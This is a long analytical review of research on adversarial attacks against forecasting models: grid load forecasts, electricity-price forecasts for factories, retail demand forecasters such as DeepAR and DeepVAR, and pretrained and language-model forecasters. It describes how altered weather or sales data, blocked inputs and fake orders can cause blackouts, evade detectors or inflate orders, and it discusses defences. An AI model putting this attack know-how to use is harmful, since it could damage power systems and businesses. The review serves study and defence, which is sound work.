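The paper's most alarming figures come from attacks that lowered the forecast. Over ten weeks of test data, with temperatures altered by up to 4 degrees, the operator had to cut off some customers (load shedding) on 27 percent of days under the substitute-based attack and 31 percent under the query-based one. The scheduled generators couldn't change output fast enough to follow the load on 90 and 86 percent of days, respectively. The paper gives no matching figures for forecasts made from unaltered temperatures, so the attacks may not have caused all of these failures.

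The reserve was too small to make up the difference. If the load is 8,500 megawatts and the forecast is 7,500, a 3 percent reserve adds only 225 megawatts. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and the midday load then exceeded the capacity of the generators that were running.

The simulation doesn't include the cost of load shedding. As a rough comparison, an hour-long shortage of 500 megawatts would cost more than the worst day of inflated forecasts if customers lost more than about $720 for each megawatt-hour they went without. Most outages probably cost customers more than that. Electricity is therefore like the critical spare part in the newsvendor examples, with an underage cost far above its overage cost. An attacker would raise the forecast to waste the operator's money, but lower it to cause a blackout.

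### Restoring power after a blackout

A grid recovering from a blackout can fail after a much smaller forecasting error. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a local network that splits into four sections after an outage. Each section reconnects customers in stages, using its own generators and a plan based on forecast loads. The researchers made the plan with false forecasts for seven points on the network, then tested it against the actual loads.

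The forecasting models use the previous 72 hours of weather and load data. The attack ranks the weather values by sensitivity and changes only the most influential ones. Changing ten values at a time increased the forecast error, on average, 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as a standard attack did. In the restoration tests, the standard attack could alter up to 72 values.

One section recovered despite the attack. Restoration failed in the other three, with budgets of four, six and eight altered values, leaving 81, 22 and 1 percent of their load without power. However, the procedure picks the most influential values again at every step, so the total altered may exceed the stated budget.

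All three failed stages had more load than forecast, but the gaps were tiny. In the worst-hit section, the actual load was 2,844 kilowatts against a forecast of 2,822, a difference of 0.8 percent. A gap of almost the same size caused no trouble at the previous stage, when the generators had more freedom to adjust. At the later stage, a limit on how fast they could increase their output made the plan unworkable.

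The study assumes that the forecasts would be accurate without an attack. But even the Swiss forecasting models, which predict the load of a whole country, are off by about 1.5 percent on clean data, and a small neighbourhood is usually harder to predict. Ordinary forecasting errors might cause the same failures. The results are therefore better evidence of too little slack in these restoration plans than of a special danger from altered weather data. Chao and colleagues suggest keeping more generating capacity free for later stages and planning for a range of possible loads, but didn't test either remedy.

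### Factories that follow electricity prices

Load forecasts also affect the decisions of electricity buyers. Some factories practise demand response, which here means producing more when electricity is cheap and less when it is expensive. (Other schemes pay customers to use less than an estimated baseline, which gives customers a reason to overstate the baseline.) In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts the next day's hourly prices on the German market. Its inputs are forecasts of load, wind power and solar power, plus the previous day's prices. The attacker knows the network's internals and can change every input.

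Because the factory has to make a fixed amount each day, false prices can lead it to buy electricity at the wrong time but not to buy too much. Suppose prices over four hours will be 40, 60, 100 and 80 euros, and the factory needs electricity in two of them. With a correct forecast, it picks the first two and pays 100 euros. If an attack lowers every forecast price by 20 euros, the same hours still look cheapest and the factory loses nothing. If it instead flips the prices around their average of 70, the forecast becomes 100, 80, 40 and 60, so the factory picks the last two hours and pays 180 euros.

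Kortmann and Cramer tested an untargeted attack, which tended to shift the whole day's forecast prices up or down, and a targeted "mirror" attack, which tried to swap the cheap and expensive hours. The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. This fits Naveiro's argument that an attack should be designed around the victim's decision.

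The researchers varied the attack rate, the maximum change to each input, from 0 to 0.5, where 1 is about one standard deviation. They judged from plots of the altered inputs that changes become easy to spot above 0.1. At 0.5, sudden jumps in the wind forecasts revealed the attack. They didn't test an automatic detector, so 0.1 is only a rough guide to what would go unnoticed.

The table shows the percentage of savings from demand response that the mirror attack eliminated in four industrial processes in November 2024.

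| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost at 0.1 | Extra cost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At the point where the attack would become noticeable, all four processes still kept more than 90 percent of their savings. Only the aluminium plant would have done better by ignoring prices, and only under an attack that someone should have noticed. In a separate test on a simplified factory, the attack did less damage in summer, because strong solar production gives prices a daily pattern that is hard to reverse.

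Real attacks could do less or more damage than these results show. Attackers would rarely know the network's internals, which would weaken their attacks. But the mirror target is a simple rule of thumb, and an attack calculated from a particular factory's schedule might cost the factory more.

### Choosing when to attack

Many forecasting attacks assume the attacker has the full history and can alter every reading. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, tested an attacker who works as new data arrive, keeps only a window of recent readings and alters fewer than 10 percent of time steps. The attacker still knows the forecasting model's internal workings. The tests used minute-by-minute electricity data from one household and from 25 houses around Austin, Texas.

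The forecaster predicts both a single next value and a range for it. The attacker waits until that range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, then attacks. This produced up to 2.17 times the error of an untimed attack on the single household and 2.42 times on the Texas houses. Neither figure is a comparison with clean forecasts.

A wide range normally means the model is uncertain, although the paper describes these as the moments when it is most confident. The attacker would then be striking when the forecast is least certain, often near peaks in demand. Errors at those moments would probably be larger even without an attack, and the researchers calculated the error only for the time steps they attacked. Some of the apparent advantage may therefore come from picking hours that are hard to predict.

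Choosing when to attack also made the attack harder to detect. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For the simplest attack on the single household, with the smallest change, the score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. The detector still caught many of the attacks, but it also flagged many clean readings, so an operator would have had little reason to trust its warnings.

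The attacks are evidence that an attacker doesn't need the full history, but because they were untargeted, they are not evidence that the same method would make anyone over-order.

### Blocking the weather data

Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, studied an attacker who blocks some of the weather data instead of falsifying them. The operator's software fills the gap with a default value, which distorts the forecast. Xu and Teng argue that blocking data takes far fewer resources than changing them, and that missing data are less suspicious because equipment sometimes fails.

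Researchers trained a neural network on four years of hourly load from a metropolitan area. An attacker could block up to six weather fields: air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed. The attacker knew the network's internals and used them to calculate which fields to block to raise or lower each forecast the most. Even when the attacker could block all six, blocking three was most often the best choice. The attacker couldn't move some forecasts in the desired direction.

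The forecast shifted more when the software filled the gaps with zeros than when it used the average of past values. Xu and Teng had rescaled each field to run from 0 to 1, so a zero for a missing temperature stands for the coldest hour in the data, even in July. An operator could instead use the last weather forecast that arrived safely, though they didn't test this.

Blocking data raised the load forecast about as much as changing every weather field by up to a tenth of its range, and larger changes to the values raised it further. Blocking consistently lowered the forecast more than changing the values did.

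### Defences and their cost in accuracy

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the forecaster on altered inputs so that it learns to forecast accurately despite them. In the standard version, described in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), they generate new ones at every round of training, because the model's weak points shift as it learns. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) proposes generating the altered inputs only once, before training starts. This saves a lot of computing and suits simple attacks, such as multiplying inputs by a fixed factor, but it probably protects less well against an attacker who calculates input changes to exploit the finished model.

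Xu and Teng used the standard approach against blocked data, generating new attacks throughout training. This generally reduced the forecast shift by more than half. But the average error on clean test data rose from 6.07 percent to 6.88 percent when they filled the gaps with averages during training, and to 6.95 percent when they filled them with zeros. Training with zeros gave better protection, even against attacks in which the software filled the gaps with averages.

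The training makes forecasts less accurate even when there is no attack. Suppose an attack would shift the forecast by 10 percent and training halves that to 5 percent. Training then removes 5 percentage points of error in each attacked hour and adds about 0.9 in every other hour, so attacks would have to affect roughly 15 percent of hours before it reduced the average error. The defence could be worthwhile at a much lower attack rate if it prevented blackouts, since a few very low forecasts can do more harm than many slightly inaccurate ones.

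Another approach is Bayesian training, which fits a range of plausible model weights instead of a single set. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022) proposed it for load forecasters in *Robust Load Forecasting Towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*. Operators can also check the weather data before using them. Chen and colleagues recommend looking for unusual inputs but didn't test a detector. Comparing two weather providers might expose a 5-degree change, but a 1-degree change could easily pass as an ordinary difference between them.

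Developers can also decide which direction of attack to guard against more strongly. Xu and Teng's training minimises

clean error + a × error under upward attack + b × error under downward attack

where each error is an average of squared misses. They set both a and b to 1, which treats over-forecasting and under-forecasting as equally serious. An operator who mainly fears blackouts could increase b, probably at the price of weaker protection against inflated forecasts.

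## Attacks on neural forecasters that predict a range of demand

The Swiss load forecasters gave one number for each hour, and the operator covered the uncertainty with a flat 3 percent reserve. A shop that follows the newsvendor rule needs a forecast of how likely each level of demand is, because its best order is a quantile of demand, such as the quantity that covers demand with probability 0.6 or 0.96. An attacker can distort the predicted range of demand as well as its average.

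### How the forecaster builds a range

DeepAR, a recurrent neural network in Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning toolkit, is a common forecaster of this kind. At each step, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next value. To forecast further ahead, the software draws a random value from that distribution, feeds it back into the network as if it had occurred, and repeats the process.

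Suppose the shop from the earlier example still expects 0.6 × the last day's sales + 0.3 × the day before's, but now with a standard deviation of 5. After selling 40 units on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, it expects 42 on Wednesday. A random draw of 44 for Wednesday would make Thursday's mean 41.4, while a draw of 37 would make it 37.2. Drawing each day in turn produces one possible future, or sample path. With 200 paths, the shop can sort Wednesday's values and take roughly the 120th lowest as the 0.6 quantile. If it orders for three days at a time, it adds up the sales within each path and sorts the totals. Adding three separate 0.96 quantiles would usually give too large an order, because all three days are unlikely to be unusually busy.

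### Finding the gradient through random draws

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, developed an attack on these forecasters. It looks for the history that minimises

size of the change + c × distance of the expected forecast from the target

They repeat the search with different values of c and keep the best result within the perturbation budget.

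The search needs a gradient, as the attack on temperatures does, but the gradient is hard to get here because the forecast is an average over random draws. A small change to Tuesday's sales changes the distribution from which the software draws, but the draw has no derivative. The average usually has no exact formula either, because every draw affects the later ones.

The researchers compared two ways to estimate the gradient. The score-function estimator leaves the paths as they are and calculates how much a change in the input would alter each path's probability:

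gradient ≈ average of (forecast value on the path × gradient of the path's log probability)

The reparametrisation estimator rewrites each draw as

value = mean + noise × standard deviation

and fixes the noise in advance. Each path then becomes an ordinary function of the sales history, so the attacker can differentiate it and average the results.

Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and one false sale raises the mean by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Under the score-function method, a path with demand of 120 contributes 120 × 20 / 400 = 6, and one with demand of 80 contributes 80 × (−20) / 400 = −4. These average to 1, but an estimate from 50 random paths would typically be off by about 0.7. With the noise fixed, every path rises by exactly 1, so a single path gives the true gradient. The increase would vary more between paths in a real network, but fixing the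 noise still produced stronger attacks in the experiments.

### Raising an electricity forecast

The researchers attacked a DeepAR model of hourly electricity use by 370 customers. The model uses the past 168 hours to predict the next 24. The attacker, who knew the model's weights, tried to raise the expected value predicted for 18 hours ahead to 1.5 times its original level and, in a separate test, to lower it to half.

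The perturbation budget, ε, limits the square root of the summed squared proportional changes. A budget of 0.8 allows an 80 percent change to one hour or a 6.2 percent change to all 168 hours. At that budget, the median over-estimation was about 15 percent and the median under-estimation 20 percent. The typical upward attack therefore achieved less than a third of the increase it aimed for. At a budget of 1.0 (7.7 percent on every hour), the downward attack lowered the forecast by at least 20 percent in 70 percent of cases. The paper plots results for other budgets but does not state the figures.

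Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute the weaker upward attack to this dataset, because they found no such gap in tests on stock prices. The upward attack still did much better than raising every reading equally. The model divides each history by its average and multiplies the forecast by that average, so raising all 168 readings by 6.2 percent would raise the forecast by about 6.2 percent. Choosing the changes by gradient raised it by more than twice as much with the same budget. However, the attacker could also lower some past readings, which someone placing fake orders can't do.

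In the paper's examples of downward attacks, the false forecast stayed close to the original for the first few hours and then dropped below it. If upward attacks behave similarly, a planner who checked only the first few hours against actual demand might approve a long-range order before the error appeared.

### A higher order with the same average

The electricity attack targeted the mean. The method also works for other statistics of the sample paths, including the average of their squared values, which, together with the mean, determines the spread. An attacker could therefore try to make demand look more uncertain without making it look higher.

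The table uses the four goods from the newsvendor examples. Real demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but the false forecast has a standard deviation of 30.

| Type of good | Clean order | Order with false spread | Clean cost | Cost with false spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perishable, thin margin | 89 | 83 | 48 | 49 |
| Worked example | 105 | 108 | 77 | 78 |
| Storable | 119 | 129 | 36 | 40 |
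| Critical part | 135 | 153 | 172 | 213 |

For the critical part, the order rises by 18 units and the expected cost by 24 percent. The average forecast is still correct, so a manager who compared it with average sales would find nothing wrong. The same manipulation lowers the order for the perishable product, because its buyer already orders less than average demand. Dang-Nhu and colleagues didn't measure how their attack affects upper quantiles, so these figures estimate the cost of a wider range but not how easily an attacker could produce one.

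*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines a robust forecaster as one whose quantiles move little, on average, when someone alters the input slightly. But an average shift of 2 units could consist of a 20-unit shift in the top tenth of the range and no shift elsewhere. If a business stocks enough to cover 96 percent of outcomes, its order would then shift by the full 20 units.

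### Protecting the forecast with random noise

Yoon and colleagues tested two defences based on noise. Randomised training adds random errors to the training histories so that the network depends less on exact values. Randomised smoothing runs the trained network, unchanged, on many noisy copies of the current history and pools the paths it predicts. Small, carefully chosen changes then have less effect because the noise partly masks them.

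On four datasets, DeepAR models with randomised training generally withstood attacks much better than ordinary ones and tended to forecast clean data more accurately. Smoothing helped in most cases against moderate and large attacks, but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. Combining the two often worked best against the strongest attacks. Only smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, which in this paper covers very small changes.

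The tests scored single-number forecasts, so they don't show how smoothing affects order size. Pooling paths from noisy histories adds the effect of the noise to the predicted range, so a shop that orders at a high quantile would probably buy somewhat more every week, even without an attack.

### Changing other series

Some forecasters use the recent history of several series together, so an attacker may not need to alter a series to change its forecast. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested this on DeepVAR, a relative of DeepAR that predicts several series jointly. The attack targeted the forecast of one electricity customer's use 24 hours ahead, in a group of ten customers. The attacker could alter only the other nine customers' histories, and only up to a fixed number of them.

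One version of the attack calculates the best changes to all the series, ranks the series by how much it altered them, and keeps only the changes to the top few. A second version learns how likely each series should be to receive false data, then draws the series and the changes at random. The researchers expected the randomness to make the attack harder to notice, but they didn't test it against a detector.

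They measured the damage as quantile loss, which penalises shortfalls and surpluses at different rates. This loss is effectively the newsvendor cost of ordering at the predicted quantile, averaged here over nine cost ratios and divided by actual demand. The first version increased the loss by 20 percent when it altered one series and by 102 percent when it altered five. The random version increased it by 50 percent and 214 percent in the same two cases.

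The attack could make large changes, of up to half the largest past value, to each of the 96 past readings in an altered series. For a shop product whose best day was 60 sales, this would be like adding as many as 30 false sales a day for over three months.

The attacker tried both to double the forecast and to halve it, and the study reports whichever produced the larger error. With five series altered at random, the average percentage error rose to 121 percent, from 38 percent on clean data. Some attacks must still have pushed forecasts far upward, because a forecast that stays above zero can't be more than 100 percent too low.

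Liu and colleagues tested noisy training, randomised smoothing and mini-max adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker and the forecaster train against each other. The table shows the quantile loss (lower is better) under the random attack.

| Series altered | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
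| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

All three defended models did worse than the undefended one when the attacker altered a single series. Mini-max helped most clearly when the attacker altered five or more series, perhaps because its simulated attacker altered about five during training. Its benefit also depends on the error measure. Under the non-random attack on five series, it lowered the quantile loss from 0.58 to 0.53 but raised the average percentage error from 75 to 96 percent.

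The attack was less reliable on road-traffic data, where altering one or three series with the non-random method slightly improved the forecasts. Mini-max did much better there, with a loss of 0.20 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.46 for the undefended model.

### A shop that learns across products

A model like DeepVAR uses other products' recent sales as inputs, so false sales of one product can directly change the forecast for another. DeepAR also learns across products, using one set of weights for all of them, but it forecasts each from its own history. False sales of one product therefore can't change today's DeepAR forecast for another, although they could affect both products' forecasts after the next refit.

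Suppose such a model forecasts patio heater sales as 0.6 × yesterday's heater sales + 0.1 × yesterday's charcoal sales. Fifty fake orders for charcoal would add 5 heaters to the forecast. The shop would then overstock an expensive product because of fake orders for a cheap one. Someone auditing the heater's sales history would find only genuine records. Checking the most influential day protected the single-series models well, but here the check would have to find the most influential combination of product and day.

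The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know how the demand series are connected. Liu and colleagues calculated false data for one customer using a model of that customer alone, then fed the data into DeepVAR. The loss on the target customer rose from 0.288 to 0.322. False data calculated with DeepVAR raised it to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

### Adversarial training with a detector

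In April 2026, Anand and Pappas reported that adversarial training with a detector could cut a forecaster's error under attack by up to 10 percent. Their forecaster is a state-space model, which summarises the past in internal values that it updates at each step. Ordinary adversarial training limits each simulated attack to a fixed size, whereas theirs used attacks that stop just short of triggering the detector.

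The 10 percent figure compares these two kinds of training, not the model before and after training. It refers to error per unit of attack, which was 0.39 with ordinary training and 0.35 with the detector. The detector-trained model had a larger absolute error, 225 kW against 154 kW, because it faced larger attacks.

They also used three other datasets to compare models before and after the new training, keeping the size of the attack the same. Error under attack fell by 5 percent for road traffic, 16 percent for river flow and 3 percent for US births. The river-flow model improved mainly because it became more accurate in general. Its error without an attack fell from 10.6 to 7.4, while the error added by the attack rose from 1.4 to 2.8. Only the traffic model became noticeably more resistant, and its forecasts without an attack became about 6 percent less accurate.

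Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. It multiplies the whole history by one factor and assumes the forecast will scale in roughly the same proportion. If demand will be 500 and the alarm sounds when a forecast misses by more than 50, the attacker can inflate the history by just under 10 percent. On the three additional datasets, this attack caused 1.4 to 3.8 times as much error as the gradient attack they compared it with. The attacker needs to know the alarm threshold and the upcoming demand, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

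### Why a larger error need not mean a larger order

Multiplying the history by a factor above 1 should push every forecast upward. Most attacks that maximise error do not push forecasts in a consistent direction. An attacker maximising squared error usually pushes each forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. An unbiased forecaster is too high about as often as it is too low, so the pushes largely cancel out.

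Suppose a forecaster is 10 units too high in half of all weeks and 10 too low in the other half, so its average squared error is 100. An attacker who can shift each forecast by 5 units could make every forecast miss by 15, raising the average squared error to 225 without changing the average forecast. Shifting every forecast up by 5 instead would produce misses of 15 and 5, for an average squared error of 125. The first attack adds five times as much squared error as the second but creates no lasting upward bias.

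The difference between steady and alternating errors matters most when an order depends on several forecasts, as in the VN2 competition, because steady errors add up. Over three weeks, a steady error of +20 units raises the order by 60 units, while errors of +20, −20 and +20 raise it by only 20, so alternating errors won't keep a warehouse overfull.

The targeted attack in *Fre-CW* (2025) avoids this cancellation by steering a forecast toward a chosen sequence, matching both its values and its repeating cycles.

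Keeping the forecast high over time is harder because successive forecasts reuse much of the same history. With a 96-hour window, one false reading can affect 96 hourly forecasts. Many attacks recalculate their changes for each forecast, so the same past hour would need several different values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* restricts the attacker to one false value per hour. On electricity transformer data, its method raised the average squared error by 11 percent, compared with 1 to 6 percent for earlier methods under the same restriction. That increase could come from a steady upward bias of about a third of the model's typical error, or from upward and downward shifts that cancel out. Dang-Nhu and colleagues altered each input history separately, so their 15 percent over-estimation might also shrink if one set of false readings had to raise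 a whole week of forecasts.

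## Attacks on pretrained and language-model forecasters

The models in the earlier experiments learned from the same kind of data they later forecast, usually earlier records of the same series. Developers train a pretrained forecaster once on a large collection of series from many fields, such as electricity use, road traffic, weather and sales. Users then apply it to their own data without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

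### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

To forecast its sales, a shop gives the model only its recent sales history, called the input window, which might cover the last 128 days. The model's weights stay the same for every user. Most of these models first subtract the window's average from each value and divide by its standard deviation. This leaves a pattern without units, which the model extends using what it learned from other series. If sales peak every seven days, for example, the forecast will usually continue the weekly peaks. The software then multiplies the result by the same standard deviation and adds the average back to get a forecast in units.

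Language models suit the same task because they also predict the next item in a sequence. LLMTime writes the sales history as text, such as "40, 50, 42", and has a general language model like GPT-4 continue the list. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that a language model can process and adds a written prompt, without changing the language model's weights. Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, sorts past values into bins, treats each bin as a language model treats a word, and predicts how likely each bin is to come next. TimeGPT, a commercial service, was trained only on time series, not text.

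### What this changes for an attacker

Anyone can download models such as TimesFM and Chronos. An attacker who can see or estimate a shop's recent sales can work out an attack on their own computer, with full knowledge of the model's weights. For a closed service like TimeGPT, the attacker can sign up as an ordinary customer and send test histories. Limiting or logging queries could protect a grid operator's private model, but it wouldn't help a shop that uses a public one, because the attacker never has to query the shop's system. The same method would work against every other user of that model.

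The input window is the model's only data about the shop, so the model estimates the shop's normal sales from it alone. If someone adds 5 fake sales to every day in the window, the average rises by 5 and the standard deviation stays the same. The rescaled pattern is therefore identical, and the forecast rises by exactly 5 units a day. As with DeepAR, multiplying every day's sales by 1.1 raises the forecast by 10 percent. The model doesn't amplify the false sales in either case, because raising the daily forecast by one unit takes about one false unit on every day of the window.

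The short memory also limits how long the damage lasts. Once the fake orders stop, the last of them drops out of a 128-day window after 128 days and no longer affects the forecast. A model that the shop refits on its own sales could keep the bias in its weights for longer.

### Language models and a 2 percent change

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a black-box attack on LLMTime (run with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral), Time-LLM, TimeGPT, and two ordinary neural forecasters, iTransformer and TimesNet. The five datasets are two sets of electricity transformer readings, weather, exchange rates and Istanbul traffic. Each forecaster used 96 past values to predict the next 48.

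The attacker may change each past value by 2 percent of the dataset's average. They first add a small random pattern to the history and check whether the forecast moves closer to a target. If it does, they shift every value by the full 2 percent in the direction the pattern moved it. Otherwise, they shift every value the opposite way. This method can take as few as two forecasts, but it is a much rougher guide to which changes work best than estimating each input's sensitivity separately, which takes two forecasts per input.

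The researchers compared the attack with random noise of the same size. The table shows how much each raised the average absolute error for three of the forecasters.

| Dataset | GPT-4, noise | GPT-4, attack | TimeGPT, noise | TimeGPT, attack | iTransformer, noise | iTransformer, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers 1 | 5% | 15% | 1% | 3% | −1% | 4% |
| Transformers 2 | 13% | 22% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
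| Istanbul traffic | 11% | 56% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Weather | 6% | 27% | 0% | 65% | 19% | 23% |
| Exchange rates | 20% | 31% | 12% | 51% | 10% | 18% |

Across eight forecasters and five datasets, the attack did more damage than noise in 37 of 40 cases. The margin was sometimes small, and noise alone did considerable harm on exchange rates, probably because a 2 percent change is large for a currency that usually moves much less in a day. Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than the two ordinary ones. The GPT-4 results support this, but TimeGPT's error rose less than iTransformer's on two of the five datasets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so newer language models may respond differently.

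These errors would not necessarily lead to over-ordering. The attack tried to make the forecast match random noise with the same average and spread as the history. A forecast that matched this noise perfectly would get the timing of demand wrong, but its total over 48 hours would be roughly the same as usual.

### Steering a pretrained forecaster upward

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best source of evidence for upward bias. They attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets, including 118 series of retail sales, with a window of 128 values. They designed one set of attacks only to increase the error and another to move the forecast to a chosen target. These targets either rescaled the clean forecast, for example by doubling it, or made it drift.

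The attacker could alter between a quarter of the window and all of it, starting with the most recent values because these usually affect the forecast most. Each change was limited to the variance of the window multiplied by a setting from 0.25 to 1. Taken literally, this rule depends on the unit of measurement. Sales with a standard deviation of 20 units have a variance of 400, so a setting of 0.25 would allow changes of up to 100 units a day. The same sales recorded in hundreds would have a variance of 0.04, and the limit would be one unit. The researchers may have meant the standard deviation or rescaled the data first, which would make the limits 5 to 20 units a day. For a shop that sells 100 units a day, even 5 units is well above the 2 percent that Liu and colleagues allowed.

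The table shows both kinds of attack. The error columns give the average increase in error on the retail sales data. The target columns show how much of the distance to a doubled forecast the attack covered, averaged over all eight datasets. A negative figure means the forecast moved further from the target.

| Forecaster | Error increase, white-box | Error increase, black-box | Distance to doubled forecast covered, white-box | Distance to doubled forecast covered, black-box |
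|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 4,528% | 399% | 62% | 51% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 217% | not tested | 48% |
| TimeMoE | 8% | 71% | −2% | 38% |
| Moirai | 116% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| UniTS | 146% | 23% | −1% | −40% |
| Chronos | not tested | 58% | not tested | −16% |

TimesFM's forecasts moved furthest on every measure. On retail sales, its error without an attack was already about 80 percent of sales, and the white-box attack increased it so much that a typical error would be dozens of times actual sales. Many of the false forecasts must have been absurd enough for any planner to notice.

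The targeted result is more worrying for a buyer. The white-box attack aimed to double the forecast, and the result missed that target by an average of 38 percent of the clean forecast. For a product with positive demand, the attacked forecast therefore averaged between 1.62 and 2.38 times the clean one. In the newsvendor example, inflating the forecast by 62 percent would raise the expected cost from 77 to about 268. By the same reasoning, attacks without access to the model's internals raised forecasts by at least 48 percent for TabPFN-TS and 38 percent for TimeMoE.

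After the attacks, the UniTS and Chronos forecasts were further from the target, but that distance doesn't show whether the forecasts rose or fell. The negative results for the black-box attack are odd, because it keeps a change only if the change brings the forecast closer to the target. The search and the final score may have measured distance differently. Chronos also makes random draws, so two forecasts from the same history can differ.

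A forecaster that resists a white-box attack may still be vulnerable to a black-box one. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its components, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this switching makes the gradient a poor guide. Their black-box attack, which tries changes and keeps the ones that help, got much closer to the doubled forecast. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which ruled out the standard gradient attack.

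Raising the whole forecast was easier than raising part of it. When the target changed only the first or last quarter of the forecast, the black-box attack moved all six models' forecasts further from the target. Making a shop overstock for one promotional week would therefore be harder than making it overstock all season. A larger attack budget didn't always help, because beyond a certain point the forecast overshot the target.

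Longer windows made forecasts from unaltered data more accurate but made attacks more damaging. With half the values altered, extending the window from 128 to 512 values increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. The attacker changed 256 values in the longer window and only 64 in the shorter one, so the comparison doesn't show that one false value does more harm in a longer window.

### A target 10 percent higher

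*Fre-CW* also aims upward, although it attacks models trained on each dataset rather than pretrained ones. The attacker knows the model's weights and tries to match this target:

target = series + 0.1 × absolute value of the series

The search uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into repeating cycles, to match the target's cycles as well as its values. It also keeps the cycles in the altered history close to the original ones. An altered electricity history, for example, would keep its normal daily cycle, which should make it look less suspicious.

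On six datasets, the attack reduced the forecast's average distance from the attacker's target by 19 to 60 percent for PatchTST, a neural network, and by 22 to 46 percent for DLinear, a simple linear model. For PatchTST's electricity forecasts, the distance fell from 0.247 to 0.154. A standard gradient attack reduced it to 0.185, and the same search without matching the cycles reduced it to 0.164, so matching the cycles helped fairly little.

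These figures don't show how far the forecasts rose. The "series" in the formula appears to be actual future demand. If it were the model's own forecast, the starting distance from the target would be only a tenth of the forecast's average size, far less than the 0.247 reported. The data are also rescaled, probably so that zero is the long-run average and one is a standard deviation. The target would then be only about 0.08 above real demand on average. Much of the starting distance must have been ordinary forecasting error, so an attack that only made the forecast more accurate would also have moved it closer to the target. A real attacker would have to guess future demand.

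### One false value for each day

The attacks on TimesFM, GPT-4 and PatchTST calculate a new false history for each forecast, so the same day may need several false values at once. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* raised this objection in February 2026.

Suppose a shop's forecasting rule extends recent trends:

next day = 1.4 × last day − 0.4 × the day before

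An attacker can change each day's sales by up to 5 units and wants every forecast to be as high as possible. To raise Wednesday's forecast, the attacker would lower Monday's sales and raise Tuesday's, so that sales appear to be climbing. To raise Thursday's forecast, the attacker would lower Tuesday's sales and raise Wednesday's.

| | False change on Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Forecast shift |
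|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on Wednesday's forecast | −5 | +5 | not used | +9 |
| Best attack on Thursday's forecast | not used | −5 | +5 | +9 |
| One value per day: Wednesday's forecast | −5 | +5 | not used | +9 |
| One value per day: Thursday's forecast | not used | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Tuesday would need to be both 5 too high and 5 too low. If the attacker adds 5 to every new day, later forecasts rise by 5 units instead of 9, so the attack keeps about 56 percent of its effect. Someone placing fake orders can't lower Monday's sales, so having to use one value for each day would weaken their attack less. The conflict also depends on the forecasting rule. With the earlier shop's weights of 0.6 and 0.3, raising every day's sales raises every forecast, so the attack keeps its full effect.

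The paper's own method adds up the gradients from every window that contains a given hour, then chooses the one false value for that hour that does the most damage overall. The method limits each change to 10 percent of the original value. The paper tests it on four forecasters, each trained on the dataset it forecasts. The table shows the average rise in squared error. In the transfer tests, the attacker calculates the changes on one model and uses them against the other three.

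| Dataset | White-box, paper's method | White-box, best earlier method | Transfer, paper's method | Transfer, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity use | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Much of the electricity figure comes from iTransformer, whose error rose by 56 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the other three. The comparison also puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave each hour a single value by picking one of the conflicting values at random. Averaging them might have worked better.

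These figures measure increases in error, so they don't show how much of an upward attack's effect would remain on a pretrained forecaster. For models that standardise their windows, the rescaling arithmetic gives a minimum. Raising every day's sales by 10 percent stays within the paper's budget, gives each day one false value and raises every forecast by 10 percent for as long as the attacker continues. How much of TimesFM's 62 percent would remain is unknown. The objection also matters less for a one-off purchase, such as a season's stock of coats, because the attacker needs to distort only one forecast.

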